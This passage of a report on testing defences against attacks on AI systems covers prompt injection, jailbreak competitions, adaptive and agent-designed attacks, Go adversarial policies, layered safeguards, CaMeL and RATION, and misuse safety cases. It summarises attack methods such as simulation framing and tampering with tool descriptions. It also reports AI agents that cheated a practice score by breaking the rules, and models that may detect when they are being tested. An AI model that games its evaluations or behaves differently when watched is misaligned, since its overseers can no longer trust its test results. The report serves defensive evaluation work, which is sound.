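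They then worked with attackers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks. They kept the other office tasks for the final test, because an attack tuned on a handful of tasks might exploit their peculiarities. On those held-out tasks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the assistant's surroundings.

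CAISI also measured success separately for five malicious goals. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and others included running a malicious program and carrying out a long sequence of steps that ended in a ransom demand. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but far more often for some goals than for others. A designer might tolerate attacks that often send a harmless email and still worry about attacks that rarely succeed in stealing files.

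### Repeated attempts

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate across the five goals rose from 57% to 80%.

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

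If each attack attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%. A success rate that looks negligible for one attempt may therefore be serious for an assistant that reads hundreds of messages from strangers.

But the formula would have badly overpredicted CAISI's result. With *p* = 57% and *k* = 25, it puts the chance that every attempt fails at less than one in a billion, while the real attacks failed 20% of the time. The 57% was an average over goals with very different success rates. In an invented example, if attacks succeed on 71.25% of attempts at each of four goals and never at a fifth, the average for one attempt is 57%. After 25 attempts, the attacks have almost certainly achieved the first four goals but not the fifth, so the average is 80%.

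The correct calculation applies the formula to each target *x* separately, using its own rate *p*<sub>*x*</sub>, and then takes the average:

mean over *x* of [ 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>*x*</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> ].

This is never higher than the figure from the average rate, and it is lower whenever the rates differ and *k* is more than 1. In CAISI's test, for the model to resist 25 independent attempts an average of 20% of the time, at least one attack must have had a success rate of about 6% or less per attempt. If the attempts weren't independent, because the model tends to repeat its response, a single rate would be misleading even for one target. Testers should therefore make repeated attempts on each target and report how success grows, rather than extrapolate from one average.

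### A crowd of attackers

A public competition has since collected far more attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The models acted as assistants that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack had to both make the assistant do something harmful and keep its final reply from revealing this. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

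For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. Stopping earlier would have given about the same success rate but fewer successful attacks, and continuing would probably have produced more. This doesn't mean that attackers found new weaknesses at a steady rate, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and one trick could produce many successes. One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the situation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

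The formula also overpredicts how many scenarios would be broken for Claude Opus 4.5. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, about 7 scenarios would have survived, but 24 did. Participants chose which scenarios to attack, so uneven effort explains some of the difference, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

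Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know less. But the rates can't be an upper bound on what the best attacker could do with the same information, because they are averages that include every failed experiment by beginners and experts. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning for most models, which may have changed how well those models resisted attack.

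Designers who reuse attacks from such a competition should check which models the attacks worked on, because a collection built by attacking weak models gives a strong model an easy test. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks sampled from successes against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions particularly for models that already resist known attacks.

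### Attackers that learn from failure

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the 2026 ICML conference, distinguishes between repeating an attack and improving it. Three language models attacked each other, and themselves, in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the target's earlier replies, while the target started each round with no memory of the earlier ones.

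| Target | Success after 1 round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have made all three models look nearly perfect. The attack's success rate was still rising at round 15, so even the higher figures depend on when the researchers stopped.

In a smaller experiment on three scenarios, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 runs when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and never succeeded when they could not. The benefit here came from learning, which the formula for independent attempts leaves out. The formula can therefore underpredict success when the attacker improves. It can also overpredict success when someone repeats one attack against very different targets.

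The choice of attacking model mattered too. Opus succeeded in 14% to 21% of its runs, depending on the target, and GPT-5.4 in only 3% to 7%. A designer who used only GPT-5.4 would have got reassuring results from a weak attacker. Language models may also refuse to write some attacks that people would try. Using all three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as using the best one alone, although it took three times as many runs.

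Averages also hid opposite weaknesses in Opus and Gemini. In a follow-up with more runs, Opus revealed a previous user's password in 30 of 60 runs, compared with 3 of 60 for Gemini. When an attacker pretended to have authority over a paper's acceptance, Gemini gave in 26 times out of 60 and Opus never did. The researchers chose these scenarios after seeing large gaps in the first results, so the follow-up shows that such weaknesses exist but not how common they are.

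### Attacks designed by AI agents

AI agents may soon do much of the work of adapting attacks to specific defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested how well agents could break image defences. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations from published research and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and had to produce adversarial examples that cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its usual level.

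The agent worked in four stages: run the defence, make its gradient computable, try a one-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the real code, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, or 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences, or 75%, but far fewer of the real ones.

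Much of the agents' difficulty came from working with the code rather than from the defences' security. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Even agents that got the code running never found a way around obfuscated gradients. The models are now old, but an agent's failure may still mean only that the code was messy.

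*Claudini* (2026) reports much stronger results on language models. Its agents designed programs that search for attack texts, which are strings that make the model produce a chosen output when added to an input. Each agent started with more than 30 published search methods and their scores. It proposed a new method, wrote the code, ran it within a fixed computing budget, studied the result and tried again, usually about 100 times.

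One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a model that judges whether requests are safe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others. The best method got past the model 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published one. A second independent run reached 75% with a quite different method, so the improvement wasn't a fluke.

In another experiment, the agents developed attack methods by trying to make three unrelated models output random strings. The researchers then used these methods for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, which its developers had trained to resist such attacks. The best methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best published method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. The attacks only had to make the model print one particular word, which is easier than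 getting an assistant to carry out a harmful task.

The agents depended heavily on earlier work. The search's remaining error fell to 0.12 when Claude Opus 4.6 had the full library of methods, but only to 2.12 when it had one basic method and access to the internet. Most of the progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings.

The agents also cheated. After running out of real improvements, one used longer strings than the rules allowed and started each search from the previous best answer. Its practice score improved but its results on new requests didn't, so a tester who relied on the practice score would have overrated the attack.

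*Claudini* concludes that this kind of search should be the "minimum bar" for testing a defence. That seems reasonable for defences whose gradients the designer can compute, because the test takes little expert time and a failure shows conclusively that the defence can be broken. Passing is weaker evidence of strength, since agents that mostly recombine published methods may miss the same weaknesses those methods miss, and the search doesn't cover persuasive plain-language attacks. Where gradients aren't available, a language model can still revise attack texts. In *AutoDojo* (2026), 28% of attacks revised this way got past PIGuard, a filter that had stopped all the fixed ones. Testers could also give the agent a deliberately weakened copy of the defence first. If the agent can't break that copy, its failure to break the real defence is very little evidence that the defence is strong.

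### Scoring errors

Even a strong attack gives a misleading result if the tester counts its successes wrongly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, attribute much of this problem to vague definitions. Developers forbid outputs that could "harm others", but people disagree about what that covers. If a model repeats a harmful sentence at the user's request, it has produced harmful text, but the user has learned nothing. People without specialist knowledge also struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

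Testers often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, which can go wrong in at least three ways. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, including harmless ones. An attack can also fool the judge along with the target, so that the tester records a strong attack as a failure. Finally, the defence may resemble the judge. If the same model filters the outputs and later scores them, the filter will remove everything the judge would have called harmful, and the defence will get a perfect score no matter how much harmful text gets through.

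Fixed rules can also misjudge whether an attack succeeded. Jain and colleagues used programs to check whether a target had revealed a secret or made a forbidden decision. Some of these programs ignored secrets that appeared in a refusal, and one treated part of a protected email address as refusal language, so it could miss a real leak. When the researchers searched the whole output instead, the number of successes rose from 108 to 152 out of 945 runs. The success rate rose from 7.9% to 15.2% for Opus and from 9.5% to 10.8% for GPT-5.4, which reversed their order.

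The broader rule wrongly counted some answers as leaks when they only repeated text that the attacker had supplied. The original rule also counted some false successes. In one scenario the attacker was supposed to get unsafe code approved, but some attackers submitted a repaired version, and the program still counted the approval as a success. Excluding the answers that seemed to involve repaired code lowered the original count from 108 to 97.

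The definition of success made a similar difference in the public competition. A program checked whether the assistant had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the final reply concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice the official success rate for attacks against it. A bank that wants to prevent unauthorised payments should probably use the higher figure, because an unauthorised payment does damage even if the assistant mentions it.

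Testers can limit these problems by scoring actions instead of words where possible, and by saving every response so that they can apply a different rule later. Saved responses are especially useful for commercial models, because developers may update a model without notice and make the original test impossible to repeat. Testers should also read a sample of the results themselves. Reading the successes, as Nasr and colleagues did, catches harmless answers that a judge has counted as harmful. Testers also have to read some of the failures to find successful attacks that the judge missed.

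## Attacks the designers did not anticipate

A test can pass all these checks and still miss an attack that nobody involved thought of. Suppose a designer claims that spammers can't beat a filter by changing two words per email, and testers try every attack they know without getting any spam through. The filter could still fail in three ways.

A spammer may evade the filter with a two-word change that the testers didn't try. The threat model already included such changes, so the designer's claim that the filter resists every attack in the model is false. The testers' score was accurate only for the attacks they ran.

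Another spammer may send the message as a picture, which a text filter can't read. The threat model doesn't include this spammer, so the designer's claim is still true and the score may be exactly right, but neither applies to pictures.

Or, a year after the filter's release, somebody may invent a better way to search for two-word changes. The testers' score would then be out of date, though it may have been the best anyone could measure when they tested the filter.

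More testing can uncover an attack method that nobody had tried, and a broader threat model can include a spammer who puts the message in a picture. Neither helps against a method that doesn't exist yet. It is often hard to tell whether a new attack was impossible when the defence was released or merely untried.

### Methods that nobody tried

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, retested seven of the prompt-injection defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. They protected a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with each defence in turn. On average, the best fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On a second model, the gap between the two averages was 11.5 percentage points.

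The two figures aren't quite comparable. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones, which needed far more resources to run, were limited to 40 cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. Easier cases could therefore explain some of the rise, but the results without a defence suggest that they don't explain most of it. Averaged over all the attacks in each set, 33.3% of fixed attacks and 32.1% of adaptive ones succeeded against the undefended model, so the two tests were about equally hard. With the filter PIGuard, the averages were 3.3% and 33.8%. PIGuard appeared to stop about nine in ten of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it didn't reduce the success rate of the adaptive ones.

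A program can generate new attacks for the model to train on. A study by He and colleagues trained the attacking program by reinforcement learning. Once the program had found an attack that worked, it kept producing variations, and most of its attacks followed two templates. Training the model on them lowered the average success rate of five fixed attack types from 33.3% to 19.6%. The researchers had kept all five types out of the training data, but two used the same templates as the program's attacks, so the average probably overstates how much the training helped. For another of the five, the success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The share of ordinary tasks the model completed also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

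He and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for variety. A language model summarised the strategy behind each attack, such as presenting the malicious instruction as an item on the assistant's to-do list. The attacker earned more for strategies not already covered by a running list. They also trained the assistant to check before each action whether the action followed from the user's request. An evolutionary search succeeded 50% of the time against a version trained only on fixed attacks, 17.5% against one trained on the varied attacks, and 7.5% against the complete defence.

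This is encouraging, though 7.5% is three cases out of 40, and the people who designed the defence also ran the attacks. The researchers also found that the assistant sometimes called an instruction untrustworthy and then carried it out.

### Attackers outside the threat model

Most research on altered images assumes an attacker who may change each colour value only slightly. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduces eighteen new kinds of distortion that break this limit, such as adding snowflakes, overlaying a wood-grain pattern or scattering coloured polygons over the picture. A gradient attack adjusts each distortion until the classifier makes a mistake. The main test averages a classifier's accuracy over eight types, none of which designers may use in training.

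ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had 0% accuracy against small colour changes and 1.6% against the eight distortions. Adversarial training on small colour changes raised these figures to 38.9% and 10.0%, but the trained model's accuracy against the polygons was only 0.7%. A designer could accurately report the 38.9% for small colour changes, but little of that protection carried over to the other attacks.

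Another model, ConvNeXt-V2, had not been trained to resist attacks. It had 0% accuracy against small colour changes, but 19.2% against the distortions and 16.1% against the polygons. It is also a larger and more accurate model, so this isn't a fair comparison of training methods. Still, the usual test would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for anyone worried about the polygons.

Tuning a defence on the expected attack can even make it worse against others. In an earlier version of the same paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier against steadily larger colour changes. They scored its accuracy against each attack, with 100 meaning it matched models trained specifically for that attack. Raising the limit on colour changes in training from 8 to 32 increased the score against the expected attack from 82.6 to 88.1, but lowered the average score against six unforeseen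 attacks from 42.2 to 31.8.

### A known trick and its successors

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, although the attacker is otherwise a weak player that loses to amateurs. The attacker gets the program to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring before the program responds to the threat. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several leading programs without a computer's help. These attacks worked even though Go should be a good place to build a robust defence, since the best programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves.

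In December 2022 KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to the program's training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against it. They also built two defended programs, one by training attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds, and the other by using a different type of neural network. The table shows how often the new attackers won. "Search" is the number of steps the defended program spent looking ahead before each move, and more search usually makes it stronger.

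| Defended program | New attack | Search | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New version of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
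| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which did not involve rings, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. Training this attacker took 6% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the gift attack and the new ring attack to KataGo's training, and by May KataGo was losing to an attack that used a larger ring.

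The new rings differed from the old ones in size, shape and what was inside them. A person who understands the trick can defend against all of them about equally easily, but the programs seem to have learned particular shapes instead of the general idea. After the nine rounds, the defended program usually beat every attacker it had trained against, but a separately trained attacker found a ring that worked, using less than 5% as much computing as the defender.

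That last attacker, however, won only 4% of its games when the program searched further ahead, and with all the defences, successful attacks took more computation to find. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation.

These attacks appeared after the defences, but the technique for training attackers was already public. Running it against the December 2023 program before release would probably have revealed the gift attack. A designer who has just fixed a known weakness should therefore retrain the attacker against the repaired system, and distrust a score based on the attack that prompted the repair.

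### Defences that nobody can update

Fawkes, a tool released in July 2020, makes small changes to photos that a person plans to post, so that a face-recognition model trained on them learns features the person doesn't really have. The altered photo is the defence, and the attacker is whoever runs the face-recognition system. According to *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), people had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021, when its developers released a major update. KataGo's developer could retrain the program after each attack, but the Fawkes update could not protect copies of photos that others had already collected.

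The person posting a photo can't know which system will process it. Fawkes and a later tool, LowKey, therefore use several known face-recognition models to compute their changes to the photo, and rely on those changes also working against other models. An attacker can save the photos and wait for a model on which the changes fail, so the protection has to withstand every new method for as long as the photo's owner minds being recognised. A revised version of *Ulixes* (2020), which proposes a different protection, cites research in which both tools failed against an attacker who waited for better technology.

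*LowKey* (2021) criticises Fawkes for being designed against the wrong attacker as well, one who trains a model on each person's photos. It also objects that the tests of Fawkes against commercial systems searched a collection of only 50 images. A real system might return its 50 best matches for a person to review, which would include everybody in a collection that small.

Artists use tools such as Glaze and Mist to stop image generators from copying their style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that these protections were "broken from day one", because the most successful attacks used only techniques that existed before the tools. Version 2.0 of both tools failed too. Better testing, with methods that had not been tried, could therefore have found the weakness before anyone relied on the protection.

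When a defence alters photos to prevent face recognition, a test at release is weak evidence of how well it will work years later. Testers could roughly estimate how quickly it will weaken by computing the alterations using only face-recognition models from several years ago, then testing the altered photos against current models. A defence that fails this test is unlikely to last, but one that passes may still fail against models released five years from now.

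### Layers that miss the same attacks

Designers often combine several defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. In general, if the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same inputs, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. With *ρ* = 0.5, the two layers in the example miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of attacks together, more than five times what multiplication predicts.

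Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected language model. Two detect unusual text, two monitor the model's internal activity, one is a prompt that encourages refusal, and one takes a vote over slightly garbled copies of the request. The seventh is a guard model that classifies requests and answers. The researchers attacked each safeguard separately and then all seven together, using 100 harmful requests three times each. The guard model did nearly all the blocking, so they also tested the other six without it.

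| How the success rate was obtained | Six layers | Seven layers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the layers' separate rates | 14% | 0.4% |
| Counting requests that beat every layer separately | 47% | 2% |
| Attacking the assembled system | 57% | 2% |
| Attacking the strongest layer alone | 65% | 3% |

Multiplying the attack's success rates against each layer made the six layers look four times as strong as they were. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests with no safeguard, so a layer that did nothing would also have a rate of 74%. Multiplying six such rates gives 16%, although the six layers together would still let through 74%. Most of the real layers had rates close to 74%. When the researchers gave every layer the same 800 attack texts, two of the seven blocked none of them and changed none of the model's answers.

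Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier than others to get an answer to, not because of the layers' designs. Adjusting for this difference in difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation between the six layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of layers whose failures clearly matched more closely than the results of two runs of the same attack on the undefended model.

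Counting the requests that beat every layer separately is more accurate than multiplying, but it still gave 47% when the true figure was 57%. The researchers attributed the gap to interactions between layers. Luck in the search could also explain some of it, because a request must succeed in six separate runs to count as beating six layers. Two runs against the undefended model had a correlation of about 0.62, which implies that both would succeed on only 67% of requests, although each succeeds on 74%.

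The seven-layer result looks much better, but it depends on the guard model and the kind of attack. The search behind these figures recombined stock sentences and got past the guard 3% of the time. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote the request after reading each reply, succeeded 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts. The seven layers together also refused 83% of harmless requests, while the undefended model refused 8%. That 83% is higher than the 60% predicted by adding up the requests that each layer refused on its own.

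The study covers small, older models and single requests, so its percentages won't apply to a current commercial system, but the arithmetic will. Designers need to test the assembled system with more than one kind of attack and measure how it handles harmless requests.

### Holding attacks back and inviting outsiders

Designers can rely less on foresight by keeping whole types of attack out of training and tuning, as Kaufmann and colleagues require. Holding back random examples of a known type isn't enough, because the training data will contain others much like them. Testers should also report results for each held-out type separately, because the average can improve while one type of attack becomes more successful, as happened in the experiment with the reinforcement-learning attacker.

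Testing a defence on held-out attack types measures how well it copes with attacks its designers haven't used. This is closer to facing an unanticipated attack than a test on familiar attacks is. But somebody still had to think of the held-out types, and they stop being unforeseen once designers train on them.

Outside testers help because they don't share the designers' assumptions. The people who found the gift attack didn't work on KataGo, and Go players online sent its developer ring positions that were missing from the first set. Outsiders may also question the threat model, as *LowKey* did with Fawkes. If outside testers find nothing, the designer learns only that those testers failed with the time, access and methods they had.

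### Proofs about every permitted attack

Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer to a particular input, so it covers even attack methods that nobody has invented yet. In the spam example at the start of this report, the best two changes lowered a message's score from 5 to 0, and the filter still blocked it. No spammer limited to two changes can get that message past that filter, whatever method they use to choose the changes.

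Large neural networks need a different approach. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and lets the classifier vote. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning answer has probability *p* above one half, no change shorter than

*r* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A change's length is the square root of the sum of its squared colour changes, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. For *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *r* is about 0.64.

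This limit is small. If an attacker changed all of the about 150,000 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image equally, each could move by less than half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Adversarial snow could easily exceed the limit, and the proof does not cover changes that large. The proof also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a certificate too. In practice the computer estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance that the certificate itself is wrong.

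A proof covers attack methods that nobody has tried or that are invented later, but not attackers outside the threat model. Its exact wording also matters, because SELENA's proof about single answers was correct but didn't protect the finished model. Proofs are most useful for data that can't be withdrawn once released, such as published statistics. Differential privacy offers such a proof, although its guarantee applies to a single record and is weaker for a person with several records.

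### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Another approach is to assume that some attack will fool the model, and to restrict what happens next. CaMeL, which fixes the assistant's plan in advance, separates the part that reads untrusted text from the part that decides which actions to take. The assistant may still repeat false information from an email in a summary.

In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) try to keep more flexibility. Before a task starts, a language model turns the user's request into rules, such as a permitted email address or a maximum payment. Records of similar tasks supply a list of permitted tools and typical amounts of activity. An ordinary program then checks every action and blocks any that breaks a rule or uses an unlisted tool. If the assistant is merely unusually active, the program prompts it to reconsider and raises the activity threshold by half.

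The researchers compared the two designs on three collections of simulated tasks. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed when nobody was attacking.

| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% / 86.0% | 53.7% / 68.3% | 38.7% / 80.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% / 42.5% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 28.4% / 68.7% |
| RATION | 0.0% / 83.6% | 1.4% / 63.3% | 16.5% / 80.4% |

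AgentDyn's tasks require the assistant to change its plan in response to what it finds. CaMeL completed none of them, so its low attack success rate there does not help a user. On DTap, where an AI agent devised the attacks, CaMeL stopped only about a quarter of them. Some of the successful attacks may have worked without adding a step to the plan. RATION's designers ran this comparison, and CaMeL's designers might have set it up differently.

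RATION's explicit rules provide its strongest guarantee. If a rule allows one email address, the program will block every other address, no matter what the assistant has read. But a language model writes the rules and may leave one out, and a rule about addresses can't stop the assistant from sending the wrong file to an allowed address. The activity thresholds guarantee much less, because after five warnings the threshold is more than seven times its original value.

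Du and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on RATION in DTap's telecoms tasks. The success rate rose from 6.4% for the fixed attacks to 12.0% and 15.7% for two automated searches. Most of the successful attacks altered the descriptions that tell the assistant what each tool does, which RATION's threat model treats as trustworthy. When the researchers added a check that restored the original descriptions, the success rate of both searches fell to 1.2%. An assistant that uses tools written by strangers would need such a check from the start, and a way to tell whether the original descriptions were honest.

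## From attack results to a decision to deploy

Even a well-designed defence usually lets some attacks through, so someone has to decide whether it is good enough to release. That decision depends not only on the attack success rate but also on how many people will attack, how hard they will try, how much harm a successful attack would do and how quickly the designer can repair the defence.

### Five steps

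The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a procedure for developers whose models could help people do harm. It calls defences against such misuse "safeguards".

1. State the requirement. A usage policy might forbid users to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The developer turns this into a claim about the safeguards, which must prevent users from doing so, and names the attackers and assumptions it has in mind.
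2. List the safeguards. They may stop a user from getting harmful answers, keep dangerous people from using the system at all, or keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence from red teams, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Outsiders should either run some of the tests or check the developer's results.
4. Plan when to test again, because people will find new jailbreaks after release.
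5. Judge whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

The order matters. A developer who writes the requirement after seeing the results can always find one that the results satisfy.

Judging whether a defence is sufficient is the hardest step. In a later article, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute says that developers still needed to know what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk.

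### Turning hours into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to get from attack results to a decision to deploy. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts a project as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

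Experts first write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. Red team members then try to get useful answers from the protected assistant, making the requests in any order and with any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each member's results form a curve showing how many requests the assistant had fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer combines these curves and extends the trend.

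A success rate alone would not distinguish an attack that takes an hour for each request from one that takes a week to find but then works on all requests.

The developer tests account bans separately, because really banning red-team members for suspicious requests would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the hours it would take to get a new one to their total. A second red team estimates those hours by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team couldn't try.

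The next thing to estimate is how long would-be misusers are willing to keep going, which Clymer and colleagues call the "willingness to pay" distribution. Suppose *a* people attempt the project each year and each success does damage *D*. Let *f*(*t*) describe how the time they invest varies, and let *p*(*t*) be the chance of success for someone who invests *t* hours. The expected damage per year is

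*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. In this model, safeguards only cause delay. Someone who would reach a certain chance of success after *t* hours with an unprotected assistant, and who needs *E* hours to evade the safeguards, reaches the same chance after *t* + *E* hours with the protected one.

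The numbers in this example are invented. Each year 100 people start a harmful project, and anyone who finishes it has a 10% chance of causing the harm. The project takes 600 hours without AI and 200 hours with an unprotected assistant. Using the assistant involves 40 requests that the safeguards should block. The red team needed three hours per request to get past the safeguards, which adds 120 hours, and would have lost eight accounts. The second team needed ten hours to replace each account, which adds 80 hours. The project therefore takes 400 hours with the protected assistant.

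| Situation | Hours needed | People willing to spend that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 600 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Unprotected assistant | 200 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Protected assistant | 400 | 8 | 0.8 |

The safeguards make 22 of the 30 people give up. The protected assistant still adds 0.6 expected successes a year to the 0.2 that would have happened anyway. If the developer had set a limit of one extra success a year, it could release the protected assistant but not the unprotected one, which would add 2.8.

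### When the assumptions fail

The argument holds only if the red team is at least as able as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them bonuses for succeeding and drop those who lag. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, since they would profit from a release. The team should also have anything a novice could get, including other AI models and jailbreaks for sale.

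If the red team is weaker than the attackers, the developer overestimates the delay. Suppose real misusers need one hour per request instead of three. The project then takes 320 hours, and if 14 people are willing to spend that long, the assistant adds 1.2 expected successes a year, which is double the original estimate and over the limit. The same thing happens if misusers can freely replace their accounts.

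The requests in the test also have to represent what misusers would ask. If they are more obviously harmful than the ones a misuser needs, the red team will again take longer than a misuser would. This is a particular problem when many routes lead to the same harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest using test tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work, so that if the red team can't get help with those, it probably can't get help with the rest.

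If somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, the assistant is unprotected until the developer repairs the defence, so the repair has to come before people can finish a harmful project. In the example, a person working 40 hours a week would need five weeks to complete the project from the beginning, even with an unprotected assistant. A repair within a month would therefore interrupt anyone who had just started when the jailbreak was published, but it would come too late for some people who were already halfway.

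Clymer and colleagues simulated such a collapse with their own illustrative numbers, and the risk took about three months to cross the threshold. They therefore allow the developer one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. A month is far too long for harms that take only a few days, and they leave that problem open.

Their model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, but a capable assistant might lead people to try who otherwise wouldn't. If the number of people in the example doubled to 200, the protected assistant would add 1.4 expected successes a year, which is above the limit.

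Finally, the assistant must behave in tests as it will in use. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues argued that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Testers now need to check this for each new model. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarises OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of being able to tell when it was in a test.

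Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They recommend choosing pessimistic values, though a developer who does this everywhere may raise false alarms about a safe system. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt such a project or when they would give up. The model is probably most useful for finding out which guesses affect the decision. In the example, if the decision depended on the price of a new account, the developer would know to study that price next.

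### What developers report

Developers publish their test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for their November successors, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

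To test the safeguards against hacking, Anthropic used a language model without safety training as an automated attacker. The attacker could call the protected model up to 400 times, saw which requests the safeguards had blocked, and could return to an earlier point and try something else. A program checked whether each attack had reached its goal. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

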